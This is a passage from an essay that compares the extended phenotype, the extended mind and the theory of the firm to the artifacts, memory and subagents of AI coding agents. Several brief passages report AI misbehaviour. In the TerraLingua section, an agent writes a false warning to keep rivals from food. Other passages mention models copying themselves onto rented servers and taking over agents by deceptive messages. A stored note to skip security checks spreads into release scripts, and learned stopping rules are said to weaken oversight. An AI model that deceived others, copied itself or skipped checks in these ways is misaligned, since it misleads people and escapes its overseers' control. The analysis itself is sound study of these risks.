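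The same dispute extends to other psychological words. According to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Loy and colleagues argue that there is no irrefutable evidence that "memory" in organisms without neurons resembles the memory that cognitive scientists study. Rorot also warns of circular reasoning. Researchers often start with what they know about brains, find similar structures in other cells, and infer that those cells process information too, so they can't then use the cells as independent evidence about how brains work. Rorot thinks the planarian research is in a better position than similar work on plants, because the idea that cells exchange information led to experiments that could test it.

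## The beaver's dam and the things AI agents build

By Bourrat and Barron's test, genes have no goals, but they can have effects far outside the body that carries them. The biologist Richard Dawkins described these effects in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its shape, chemistry and behaviour. Dawkins saw no good reason to limit the phenotype to the body. If a beaver's genes affect how it builds, then its dam is one of their effects, just as its teeth are, and belongs to its extended phenotype. In this sense, the dam is part of the beaver whether or not the beaver controls it.

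### Dams, stone cases and drowning crickets

A dam turns a stream into a lake, where a beaver can swim to its food and stay out of reach of predators on land. Genes that lead beavers to build better dams therefore tend to leave more copies of themselves. According to *extended phenotype* (2008), a reader's notes on Dawkins's book, Dawkins counts the lake as well as the dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, just like a part of its body.

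Caddisfly larvae live under water, and many build portable cases, some out of tiny stones. Suppose that one allele, or version of a gene, makes a larva choose dark stones and another makes it choose light ones. The allele affects the case through the larva's eyes, nerves and legs, but an allele for dark skin also works through a long chain of causes. In Dawkins's view, a geneticist can ignore the details of either chain and need only show that a difference in the gene makes a difference to the result.

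A gene's chain of effects can also run through another animal's body. A hairworm grows inside a cricket and, once mature, makes the cricket jump into water, where the worm emerges and breeds. The cricket often drowns. If some worms have genes that produce more reliable jumps, the jump is part of the worm's phenotype, even though the cricket performs it. In the short piece *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, Dawkins imagines a research centre in 2032 with a wing for geneticists who study host behaviour in this way. They care little which organism a gene comes from, and they expect genes from several organisms to affect a single trait.

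### An architect's building and a beaver's window

Every animal changes its surroundings, so the idea needs a limit. In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, a 2004 reply to his critics, Dawkins reserves the term for "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". That means some of the differences between structures must result from differences between their builders' genes, and those structural differences must affect how well the genes get copied.

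An architect's office block fails this test, because a successful design does not spread the alleles that distinguish its architect from others. Genes may help explain why humans can design buildings, but they don't explain a particular design choice, such as a glass front.

*Mind* (2013), an essay on archaeology, makes a similar point with a beaver. If people taught a beaver to put a window in its dam, its offspring would still build dams without windows, so the dam is part of the beaver's phenotype but the window is not. The essay argues against archaeologists who treat human artifacts as phenotypic traits like birds' nests. However, *The gene's-eye view of culture* (Baumard, André and colleagues, 2023) treats cultural products as extended phenotypes.

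Part of the disagreement is about the definition. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* cites a looser definition that covers any change an organism makes to its environment that might affect its reproductive success. By that definition, an office block could count if it made the architect rich enough to raise more children. Valentino and Greenspan (2019), in *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine*, include only a gene's effects on organisms that don't carry it, which covers the cricket's jump but not the dam.

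Science 2.0 complains that Dawkins admits at the start of his book that it contains no testable hypotheses. That may be true of his general way of looking at genes, but researchers can test a claim about a particular structure. For example, they could breed only from the silkworms with the thickest cocoons and measure the cocoons of their descendants.

### What the dam does to the beaver

The physiologist J. Scott Turner starts from what a structure does in use. In *The Extended Organism* (2000), he treats a termite mound as an organ of the colony because it uses wind to replace stale air with fresh, much as lungs exchange gases. Dawkins can accept the comparison, and his imaginary institute displays termite chimneys next to animals' heat-exchange organs. By his test, however, the mound is a phenotype only if termites' genes produce differences between mounds that affect the copying of those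 genes.

Kevin Laland and other biologists object that Dawkins's account is incomplete. They study niche construction, which is how organisms change the conditions under which they and other species evolve. Laland and Sterelny (2006) contrast this approach with George Williams's view that organisms adapt to their environment and never the reverse. The standard account of the dam covers its effect on the genes for building dams. *What's new about niche construction theory?* points out that the dam also creates a lake and changes the flow of the river. The lake can then favour different versions of other genes, such as those that affect swimming or resistance to disease. Young beavers may inherit the lake as well as their parents' genes.

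Niche construction also includes effects that are not adaptations. *An introduction to niche construction theory* gives the example of seabirds whose droppings turn shrubby islands into grassland. The droppings are not an extended phenotype, but they may affect how the islands' species evolve.

Dawkins addresses this breadth in a passage of his 2004 reply quoted in *The problem with niche construction* (2011). Following the philosopher Kim Sterelny, he separates by-products of an animal's way of life from changes that benefit the animal making them. He would call the by-products "niche changing" and keep "niche construction" for the beneficial changes, as a special case of the extended phenotype. This distinction accounts for the droppings better than for the lake. The dam is plainly an adaptation, but Laland argues that it also affects the evolution of genes that had nothing to do with building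 it.

How much those effects matter is an empirical question. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, sceptics and an advocate agree that standard evolutionary theory can study any of these cases, but the advocate argues that the choice of framework still affects which predictions biologists think to make. In *Building behavior does not drive rates of phenotypic evolution in spiders*, Wolff, Wierucka and colleagues (2021) compared spiders that build with spiders that don't, and found that building explained little of the variation in how fast their bodies evolved. This is evidence against a large effect on the builder's own body, at least in spiders, but it is little evidence about effects on behaviour or on other species.

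### What an AI agent leaves behind

A coding agent also changes its surroundings, and some of what it makes remains after it stops running. To apply Dawkins's test, we first need to identify what corresponds to genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats AI agents themselves as the things that evolve. They vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new versions from old ones, and accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents are more likely to replace others. On this view, the closest counterpart to an agent's genes is its model's weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts in training.

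If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, all the copies have the same weights. Their programs and notes differ because their tasks, instructions and random choices differ, so these differences fail the test for the same reason that the office block does. The things that agents leave behind can still spread and change by other routes:

| What the agent leaves | What others may copy | What varies | What decides which versions last |
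|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program or parts of it | How it does its job | Tests, reviewers and users |
| A stored file | The file | Its contents and format | Whether anyone needs it; when someone deletes it |
| A note for later runs | The note, or a rule based on it | The advice | Whether later runs find it and judge it useful |
| A rented server | Often nothing, but perhaps the setup script | The software and settings | Who keeps paying, and for what |
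| A message to another agent | The wording or the request | How the sender puts it | Whether the recipient acts on it or passes it on |

In every row, people and programs copy the artifact or something derived from it, which doesn't necessarily produce more copies of the weights that wrote it. A popular script can spread to thousands of projects after the model that wrote it has gone out of use.

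Training comes closer to passing the test. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning to write code, they score its programs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring programs more likely. The weights affect the code, which in turn affects which weights survive, although developers usually adjust one set of weights rather than choose among rival sets. A rented server could also pass if some versions of a model were more likely than others to rent servers and run copies of themselves there, but a server that only processes a customer's data would not.

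Notes that an agent leaves for later runs fit the beaver comparison less neatly. A beaver can't pass on the window in its dam, but an agent that discovers a useful trick can write it down, and the next run can use it without any change to the weights. The note is both something the agent built and something its successors inherit. Niche construction describes this better than the extended phenotype does, because the note changes the conditions in which later agents work. Dawkins's distinction still helps, since a note written for later runs differs from a log file that accumulates as a by-product of other work.

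Orange Pill Wiki's *Extended Phenotype (Dawkins)* describes language models themselves as extended phenotypes of human culture, with languages, mathematics and institutions in the role of genes. It also counts the printing press as an extended phenotype of genes for language and symbolic thought, but that claim fails Dawkins's test unless printers and other people differ in those genes. The claim about culture is more likely to pass. If a phrase in the training data makes a model more likely to repeat it, and people then copy the model's text, the phrase has helped to produce something that spreads it.

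### Notes that outlast their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which agents die but their notes can remain. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts at most 3,000 steps. All the agents use the same language model. They need food for energy, and die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. An agent can spend energy to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality scores, such as openness and dominance. Each score has a 50 percent chance of a random change.

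Agents can also create artifacts, which in this world are named pieces of text. The creator decides how long an artifact lasts, and it can last indefinitely. When another agent enters the artifact's square, the text becomes part of the prompt for that agent's language model, so it can influence what the agent does next. In one case, an agent left markers along a path, and other agents later used them to navigate and find food.

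The researchers measured what the notes contributed by comparing the main version of the world with one in which agents could write artifacts but could not see any. They ran each version five times. A separate AI system read the records and judged how new each artifact was and which earlier ones had influenced it.

| Average result | Agents can read artifacts | Agents can't read artifacts |
|---|---|---|
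| How long the population lasted | 1,671 steps | 2,251 steps |
| Artifacts per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Artifacts judged highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Complexity of the text | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When agents could read the artifacts, they wrote more of them and built on earlier ones. The longest lines of descent averaged 175 artifacts. In one line, greetings and offers to cooperate led to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a detailed plan that also drew on maps of food. But most artifacts scored zero for novelty, so a long line may contain many near-copies. The comparison of lineages is also less informative than it looks, because agents that can't see artifacts have little chance to build on them.

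Readable notes also didn't help the population last longer. The researchers suggest that agents without them survived longer because they had less to think about. This doesn't show whether notes helped *some* agents to leave more descendants than others in the same world, which is what Dawkins's test requires. On the other half of the test, the complexity of artifacts doesn't seem to depend on having inherited traits, since it still averaged 0.68 when the researchers removed the personality scores. The traits may still affect what agents write about.

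One artifact was a better candidate for an extended phenotype. An agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south. In its recorded reasoning, it wrote that it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path. Such warnings would meet both of Dawkins's conditions if agents with certain inherited scores wrote more of them and had more children because of the extra food, but a single warning can't show that either condition is met.

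The artifacts evolve more clearly than the agents do. *TerraLingua* notes that the simulator's fixed rules determine how personalities mutate, while the agents decide which texts to keep, combine or replace. In one run, an agent wrote an artifact at step 2,603 ordering everyone to report to a certain square. Agents answered with a series of manifestos for independence, and at step 2,790 another artifact renewed the demand for obedience. The writer of the first order must have been dead by then, since no agent lives more than 100 steps.

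### Tracing the descendants of a bad note

When artifacts have descendants, deleting one may not undo its effects. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 works on agents that save parts of their experience and use them again. They describe an agent at step *t* as four kinds of stored material: the weights, the memory, the tools and skills, and the rules for organizing work. After a task, the agent produces a set of possible updates, Δₜ, and selects one, δₜ*, which may be to change nothing. A function *U* then applies it:

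Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ*)

Here *A* is the agent, and its next version depends on the old one and on the chosen update. The possible updates supply variation, the choice among them is a form of selection, and the saved material carries the result forward. The model places files and web pages outside the agent's boundary, but material the agent reads there becomes part of it when the agent saves that material to memory for later use.

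Suppose a coding agent writes a note, "The security check fails on the test server, so skip it." The advice is sensible for that server. A later run combines it with other notes into a general rule to skip failing checks, and another agent builds the rule into a script for releasing software to customers. Nobody wrote anything malicious, but the advice now applies in places where it is dangerous. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless material can become unsafe in this way when it lasts longer, gains authority or reaches more tasks. They also point out that permission to store a document doesn't include permission to treat it as an instruction, and that an update's success on one task does not justify using it everywhere.

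Deleting the original note would leave the rule and the script in place. Blocking the script once would stop a single release, but the rule could still lead another agent to write a similar script. To repair the fault, someone has to find every descendant of the note that could become active again and check that none returns as the agents keep learning. Chen and colleagues find plenty of work on controlling what agents store and retrieve, but little evidence on repairing descendants. They use the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to show why tracing them matters, though self-modification may not have been the cause.

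### Built things and controlled things

A dam remains an effect of a beaver's genes after the beaver dies, but the beaver no longer controls it. An agent in the TerraLingua world can lose control of a note much sooner. While the agent carries the note, it can keep or destroy it. Once the agent puts the note down where others can read it, they can also rewrite, take or destroy it. An agent therefore has to give up control of an artifact to guide strangers with it. If we define the agent by what it controls, the note stops being part of the agent just as it begins to influence others.

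Control can also exist without the connection Dawkins describes. If an operator gives a coding agent a server, the agent controls what runs there, even if nothing on the server ever affects which models developers keep. If the hairworm can hold back the cricket's jump as well as cause it, the jump falls within the worm's control-defined self, but the cricket does not become part of the worm as an organism. The cricket still carries its own genes, which built its legs and gain nothing when it drowns. Similarly, an agent that takes over another with a deceptive message may direct everything the other does without having built it or shared its weights.

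Several builders can share an extended phenotype more easily than they can share control. The genes of thousands of termites may affect the shape of one mound. Similarly, two coding agents can both improve a script, but neither controls whether the script exists if the other can delete it.

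## Otto's notebook and the memory and tools of an AI agent

An agent that leaves a note for strangers gives up control of it, but people also keep notes for themselves and rely on them as they would on memory. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that such notes can be part of a person's mind. If this is right, an agent can grow by coming to depend on something, even something it doesn't control.

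### From Tetris to a museum address

In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 0.3 seconds with the game's button, including the time to select it, and about a second in the imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape would fit, not just to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the game does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, the button's should too, because only the location of the computation differs. Under their general rule, which became known as the parity principle, we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would readily count it as thinking had it happened inside.

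Clark and Chalmers then turn to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was there before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person is thinking at the moment. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had a standing belief about the address before he looked it up, and that this belief was in his notebook.

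In *Memento's Revenge*, a paper of replies to critics, Clark responds to the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address itself when he looked. Clark argues that we don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it. Otto uses his notebook just as habitually, so the extra step adds nothing to the explanation of what he does.

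Not every book or website counts as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at its contents, and he automatically believes what he reads there. Finally, he consciously accepted each entry earlier, which is why it is there. They are unsure about this last condition, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing, and Clark later dropped it. By the shorter list, a book at home does not count, and neither does a phone with Google, because people don't automatically believe what a search turns up. Brief interruptions don't matter, so Otto keeps his beliefs while he is in the shower and can't read his notebook, just as Inga keeps hers while she is asleep.

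### Reliance without control

All four conditions concern how Otto relies on the notebook and how closely it fits into his thinking. None requires him to be able to ensure or prevent anything. Suppose he replaces the notebook with an online service that records what he tells it and reads it back when he asks. He uses it all day, gets answers at once and believes them, and it contains only what he has accepted. But the company that runs it can delete any entry or restore one he has deleted. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the entries are among Otto's beliefs, yet they are outside his control-defined self because he doesn't control whether they survive. If Otto has the only key to a storage unit full of old newspapers, he can keep the papers or burn them, so they are inside his control-defined self. But he never reads them, so they are not part of his mind by Clark and Chalmers's conditions.

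The two boundaries also move for different reasons. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks, unlike brains, exist in a shared space where other people can tamper with them. Clark replied that this matters only if Otto feels he has to guard against it. If Otto began to suspect tampering and double-checked every entry, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. A groundless suspicion could therefore shrink Otto's mind without reducing his control of the notebook. A neighbour who secretly rewrote entries would reduce his control, but if Otto didn't notice, the notebook would still meet Clark's three conditions.

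Applied strictly, the control test gives an odd result, because Otto has more control over his notebook than Inga has over her memory. He can copy an entry or cross it out, but she can't delete the museum's address from her memory or guarantee that she will remember it. Anyone who defines Inga by what she controls therefore has to count her memory as part of the core that does the controlling, and needs a reason other than control for doing so. That reason could be that she relies on her memory constantly.

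### Part of the mind or a tool for it

Many critics accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that this makes it part of his mind. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that coupling a thing to a mind does not make it part of that mind. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert 2004) makes a similar point about explanation. A historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

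Besides appealing to coupling, Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job as Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa think the two are too different for that. In their 2001 article, they argue that words on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states don't get their meaning that way. Clark replies that someone may solve a problem by imagining the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, which is plainly thinking even though the meaning of the overlap is conventional. He also points out that Adams and Aizawa admit they don't know to what extent every mental state must have non-conventional meaning.

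They also argue that human memory follows regularities that notebooks don't, such as people's tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best. Clark replies that processes within the brain may differ from one another just as much, and that stored information counts as a belief because of how it guides reasoning and action. Rupert doubts that such a broad category would help psychologists. He imagines talking with someone who keeps track of the conversation by writing it down and leafing back through the pages, which would ruin the conversation. This example shows that paper can't replace the memory people use from moment to moment. It is weaker evidence against Otto's case, which concerns only his standing beliefs, because he can take a few seconds to look up an address.

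Rupert prefers an "embedded" view, on which thinking depends heavily on outside objects but does not extend into them. Both views predict that Otto will get lost without his notebook, so watching him can't settle the dispute. Clark and Chalmers favour their view because it explains Otto and Inga in the same way, while Rupert favours his because it doesn't change the ordinary idea of a person.

### Too many telephone numbers

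Rupert also argues that without the condition of past endorsement, the mind becomes absurdly large. When he was writing, anyone with a phone could ask a directory assistance operator for a number. The service was always available and easy to use, and callers believed what the operator told them. By the other three conditions, Otto would have known the number of everyone in the directory before he ever called. Requiring past endorsement avoids this, because he has never considered most of those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the head regains the special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to deny it. Rupert allows that they could accept this, but thinks the notebook then looks more like a tool Otto uses.

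The control test excludes the directory without referring to consciousness, because Otto can't add, change or remove a stranger's number. But the test can still make an agent too large. Rupert mentions that a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke. If she can also delete it, the test makes the whole database part of her, even if she has never read any of it.

### A demon, a shared notebook and the self

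Something that meets the four conditions could even control the person. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines that Elsa once mistook a demon for a virtuous being and let it decide what she should believe. The demon now puts thoughts directly into her mind. It never sleeps, and Elsa receives the thoughts without effort and can't help believing them. Gertler suggests that Elsa's original permission satisfies the fourth condition. The demon would then be part of Elsa's mind, yet if she wondered whether something outside her was controlling her thoughts, the natural answer would be yes. The control test also places the demon outside Elsa, because she controls nothing about it. If the demon can both cause and prevent her thoughts, they are part of the demon's control-defined self.

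Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin, Ingo, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. A single entry would then be a belief in two minds. She finds this hard to accept because people seem to have access to their own beliefs that nobody else has, whereas Otto and Ingo find out what is in the notebook in exactly the same way. Clark considers a similar objection and replies that private access may just be a fact about how human brains work. He argues that his memories would still be his if scientists found a way to tap into them.

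Gertler agrees that Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have the same status, but she puts both outside the mind. In her view, only occurrent states, such as present thoughts and sensations, make up the self. Clark and Chalmers rejected this view because a self made of passing thoughts would have little to hold it together over time. Gertler answers that a lasting body could unify a person's thoughts without being part of the self, just as cars from one factory form a unified group because of their shared origin, although the factory is not one of the cars. This would give the self some continuity, but it would still be empty during dreamless sleep.

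Someone can accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind but deny that it is part of Otto. Clark and Chalmers infer an extended self from an extended mind, but Olson (2011), in *The Extended Self*, argues that this follows only if thinking beings are bundles of mental states. If Otto is such a bundle, and one of his beliefs is in the notebook, then part of Otto is in the notebook. But if he is a living animal that has beliefs, one of them could be in the notebook without any part of him being there, just as a woman can have savings in Zurich without being partly in Switzerland. Clark himself once hesitated over whether the self leaks into its surroundings. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, quotes his 1997 answer as "Yes and No".

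Whether the notebook is part of Otto affects how serious it is to take it away. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Olson is right, a thief who takes Otto's notebook may rob him of beliefs and do him great harm, but does not take a part of him. Defining an agent by what it controls avoids Olson's objection, but only because it makes controlled things parts of the agent by definition, instead of inferring this from where the agent's mental states are.

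### People who redraw their own boundaries

Clark later argued, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), that no single boundary marks out a person for life. He was replying to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who treats the edge of the mind as a Markov blanket and places it where the senses deliver their signals and where commands leave, mainly in the spinal cord.

Clark accepts that living things need boundaries, but denies that any one boundary is fixed or privileged. Each cell in the body has its own, and smaller boundaries nest inside larger ones. Boundaries also change over time. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so no single set of boundaries lasts for the insect's whole life. Clark regards the insect as a process that builds one boundary after another, and he thinks people do something similar when they learn, as many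 do, to think with pen and paper. If someone received a surgically implanted lens that detected infrared light, and learned to act on what it showed her, Clark thinks it would be arbitrary to say that her senses still ended where they used to.

A hunter with a gun copes better with a tiger, but Hohwy's best point is that this combination is temporary, and that in the long run the thing that keeps itself going is probably just the organism. Clark replies that the organism also keeps changing, and that biology and culture equip people to keep adopting new tools. This is a good reason not to exclude a tool merely because a person acquired it late, but it leaves open how long or how thoroughly someone has to use a tool before it counts as part of the agent.

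Clark also concedes that Markov blankets can't settle whether something is part of thinking or only an input to it. In an experiment he discusses, people read sentences about emotional events more slowly after Botox had stiffened their faces. Facial movements seem to help people understand such sentences, but we could draw a blanket with the face inside or outside it. By contrast, *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes using blankets to set precise criteria for where a mind ends, and concludes that some minds include objects in their surroundings.

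### The model and the program around it

Clark and his critics agree that Otto's brain is part of him and argue about what else is. An agent built on a language model has a less obvious starting point. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into the model, which it calls the learned core, and the software that engineers write around it, which it calls the runtime. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who separated mind from body.

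Suppose a user asks the coding agent from earlier sections to fix a bug. The runtime writes a prompt containing the request, a list of available tools and any saved notes it selects. The model responds with text that includes a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The runtime checks whether the agent has permission to run the command. If it does, the runtime runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating the process until its stopping rule applies. The runtime and the model exchange only text or structured data, so the model has no direct information about how many attempts remain unless the runtime includes the number in the prompt.

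Otto decides when to open his notebook and which page to read, but the runtime often makes those decisions for the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that what lies outside the model can include memory and the selection of actions, which many people regard as central to thinking, as well as aids like a notebook or a calculator. We would certainly count deciding what to recall and when to stop as thinking if a brain did it. By the parity principle, the runtime is therefore a stronger candidate than Otto's notebook for being part of a mind, even though the model controls very little of the runtime.

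The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime words its prompts, stores its notes and handles failed attempts. Small changes to the runtime can also reveal abilities nobody knew the model had. The agent's abilities therefore depend on both the model and the runtime. Rupert could accept this and still describe the runtime as part of the model's environment.

### The four conditions applied to a coding agent

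We can apply the four conditions to the coding agent without settling whether language models are conscious if we replace conscious endorsement with a simpler requirement, that the agent accepted the material during earlier work and saved it for that reason. The last column of the table treats the model as the core and lists what it controls.

| Component | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past endorsement | Control by the model |
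|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, they come from training | None |
| Runtime | Yes | Only to what it puts in the prompt | Mostly | No, engineers wrote it | Very little |
| Memory file | If the runtime always loads it | Yes, once loaded | Often | Yes, if an earlier run wrote it | Yes, if the model may edit and delete it |
| Shell | In most tasks | Yes | Usually, for the results of commands | No | Which permitted programs run |
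| Rented server | In some tasks | While the rental lasts | Depends on the data | Only for data that the agent chose to save | What runs there, within the provider's limits |
| Subagent | When the agent calls it | Yes, by message | Not if the agent is careful | No | Whether it works, but not how well |

Requiring past endorsement would exclude an AI agent's weights, as the control test does. This exclusion supports Clark and Chalmers's doubts about the requirement. Constant use explains much better why the weights belong in the agent's core.

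The memory file is the closest counterpart to Otto's notebook, and it can pass every test in the table. But trusting the file automatically is dangerous if it contains a bad note, like the earlier one about skipping a security check. A careful designer might make the agent verify each note before using it. By Clark's standard, this would make the file less a part of the agent's mind, although the agent could still edit and delete it.

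The shell is more like the Tetris button, because the agent uses it mainly to act rather than to store beliefs. An agent that runs a short program to add up a thousand numbers uses the shell for work that would count as thinking if the model did it step by step. A server that only processes a customer's data resembles the storage unit full of newspapers, since the agent controls what runs there but does not rely on it for its own thinking.

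Subagents are more like other people. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can hold some of another's beliefs if the two are unusually dependent on each other. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife, Nell, to recognize people for him at tournaments. A subagent that kept the history of a long project might play a similar role if the main agent always consulted it and believed its answers. The main agent might still have no way to ensure that those answers were right.

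The situation of Gertler's twins is ordinary for software, since several runs of the coding agent may share a memory file. If the file is part of each run's mind, those minds overlap. But the file is outside each run's control-defined self if the other runs can delete it.

The division between model and runtime is also changing. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of tool use, so a model may learn which tool to choose, what to save and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this trend will continue unless developers deliberately resist it, and warns that it will make agents harder to oversee. Engineers can read and change a stopping rule in the runtime, but a rule the model has learned is much harder to find. If they then remove the runtime's rule, the model gains control over when it stops, even though the model and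 runtime together may behave as before.

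## The firm that buys its supplier, and the agent that takes over its subcontractors

A coding agent that needs its code tested can pay another company's agent to do it, or start and direct its own subagent. Companies have long faced the same choice. A carmaker can buy car bodies or buy the firm that builds them. If a company consists of what it controls, buying the firm makes the carmaker larger. Economists have studied when this kind of growth creates or destroys value.

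### The cost of using a market

In the 1930s, economists usually described an economy as running itself, with prices moving workers and materials to wherever they were worth most. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this description fails inside a firm. A workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because a price has changed. Coase quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who called firms "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation", and asked why firms exist at all.

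Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees, in return for pay, to obey directions within certain limits. The contract leaves out the details because the employer often doesn't know in advance what work she will need. Coase added that a contract with no limits at all would be voluntary slavery.

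On this account, a firm grows when the person in charge takes over transactions that the market could have handled, and shrinks when she gives them up. This comes close to measuring a firm by what it controls, because workers agree in their employment contracts to follow orders within set limits.

Directing people has costs too, or a single firm would produce everything. Coase thought that as a firm grows, its manager makes more mistakes and uses people and machines less well, especially when the work is varied or spread over a wide area. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

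### Hold-up and the decisions a contract leaves out

Coase did not explain in much detail which transactions belong inside a firm. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, argues that this depends mainly on whether a transaction requires specific assets, which would lose much of their value in any other use. A buyer may have many possible suppliers at first, but once one of them has built a factory for that buyer's needs, the two depend on each other. If something happens that their contract does not cover, either can take advantage of the other. Williamson predicts that firms will buy standard goods on the market and bring work in-house when it needs specific assets. He cites a count of more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, which he says broadly support the theory.

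Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. Their long-term contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, the mine's owner finds that it can save money by digging high-ash coal, which is more expensive for the plant to burn. The contract allows this, and bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching back. Economists call this hold-up. A power company that expects it may instead build its plant halfway between several mines, even though it will then pay more for transport.

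Buying the mine would solve the power company's problem. Grossman and Hart (1986) explain why in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They define a firm as the assets it owns or controls, and owning an asset as having the right to decide how it is used in every situation a contract does not cover. They call these rights residual control rights. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. Likewise, a power company that owns the mine can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses to supply it.

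Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership of an asset to the right to keep others from using it. This right gives the owner some power over workers, because those who need a machine have a reason to please whoever can take it away. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer of an independent firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The owner therefore controls who uses the machine and strongly influences how they work, but does not control them as she controls the machine.

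### A purchase that destroys value

Grossman and Hart argue that firms don't keep merging because the buyer takes over the supplier's residual control rights, and losing them can change what the supplier finds worth doing. Otherwise, it seems that the combined firm could never do worse than the two separate ones, since the buyer could let the supplier carry on exactly as before and intervene only when that would help. Coase had argued that one owner can manage only so much, but Grossman and Hart reply that the owner could hire another manager.

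Suppose a supplier can spend 6 to find a better way of using a machine, and the improvement would raise the joint value of its business with a buyer by 10. The two can't describe the improvement in a contract beforehand, so they bargain afterwards and split equally whatever gain depends on their agreeing. If the buyer owns the machine, the supplier can't use its idea without the buyer's agreement, so they bargain over all 10. If the supplier owns the machine, it can serve other customers with it and realize 8 of the gain without the buyer, so they bargain over only the remaining 2.

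| Who owns the machine | What the supplier could gain elsewhere | Its half of the rest | Its total gain | After spending 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| The supplier | 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The supplier invests only if it owns the machine. The investment would create a net value of 4, of which the supplier would get 3 and the buyer 1. If the buyer takes over the machine, it controls more than before, but the supplier won't invest and that value is lost. Garrabrant's tables would not capture this loss. They show that two agents who form a team each keep all their options, but not which option each agent will still find worthwhile.

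In other cases, buying the asset creates value. Suppose the *buyer* can spend 6 to create 10, and could still realize 8 of that without this supplier, but only with the machine. The buyer then invests only if it owns the machine. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more.

Ownership also affects people who will never own the asset. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a style of cooking that is worth 240 to a tycoon, the yacht's only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to reach an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get a third of the 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because another skipper would be easy to find. He would then get half, or 120, so he learns. The tycoon's ownership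 creates a net value of 140 because the chef no longer has to bargain with the skipper.

A buyer might try to avoid the loss in the first example by promising to let the supplier keep its profits and to intervene only when both would gain. Williamson argues that neither side could rely on such a promise. After the purchase, the buyer runs the accounts and can shift profits to itself by changing the prices that one part of the firm charges another. The supplier may take less care of machines it no longer owns.

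The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a different objection, that a clever enough contract could make ownership unnecessary. In Hart's version, the mine's manager states what it costs her to supply the coal, and the contract sets her pay accordingly. The power company can accept her figure or challenge it with a lower one, in which case she pays a fine and may then supply coal at a price halfway between the two. If her figure was honest, she would lose money at that price, so accepting it would show that she had exaggerated. The contract also penalizes false challenges, so the manager does best to tell the truth, and the contract can reward her for cutting costs just as ownership would. Hart knows of no one who has used such a contract. He concludes that people are not fully rational, and that theories of the firm have to allow for this.

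### General Motors and Fisher Body

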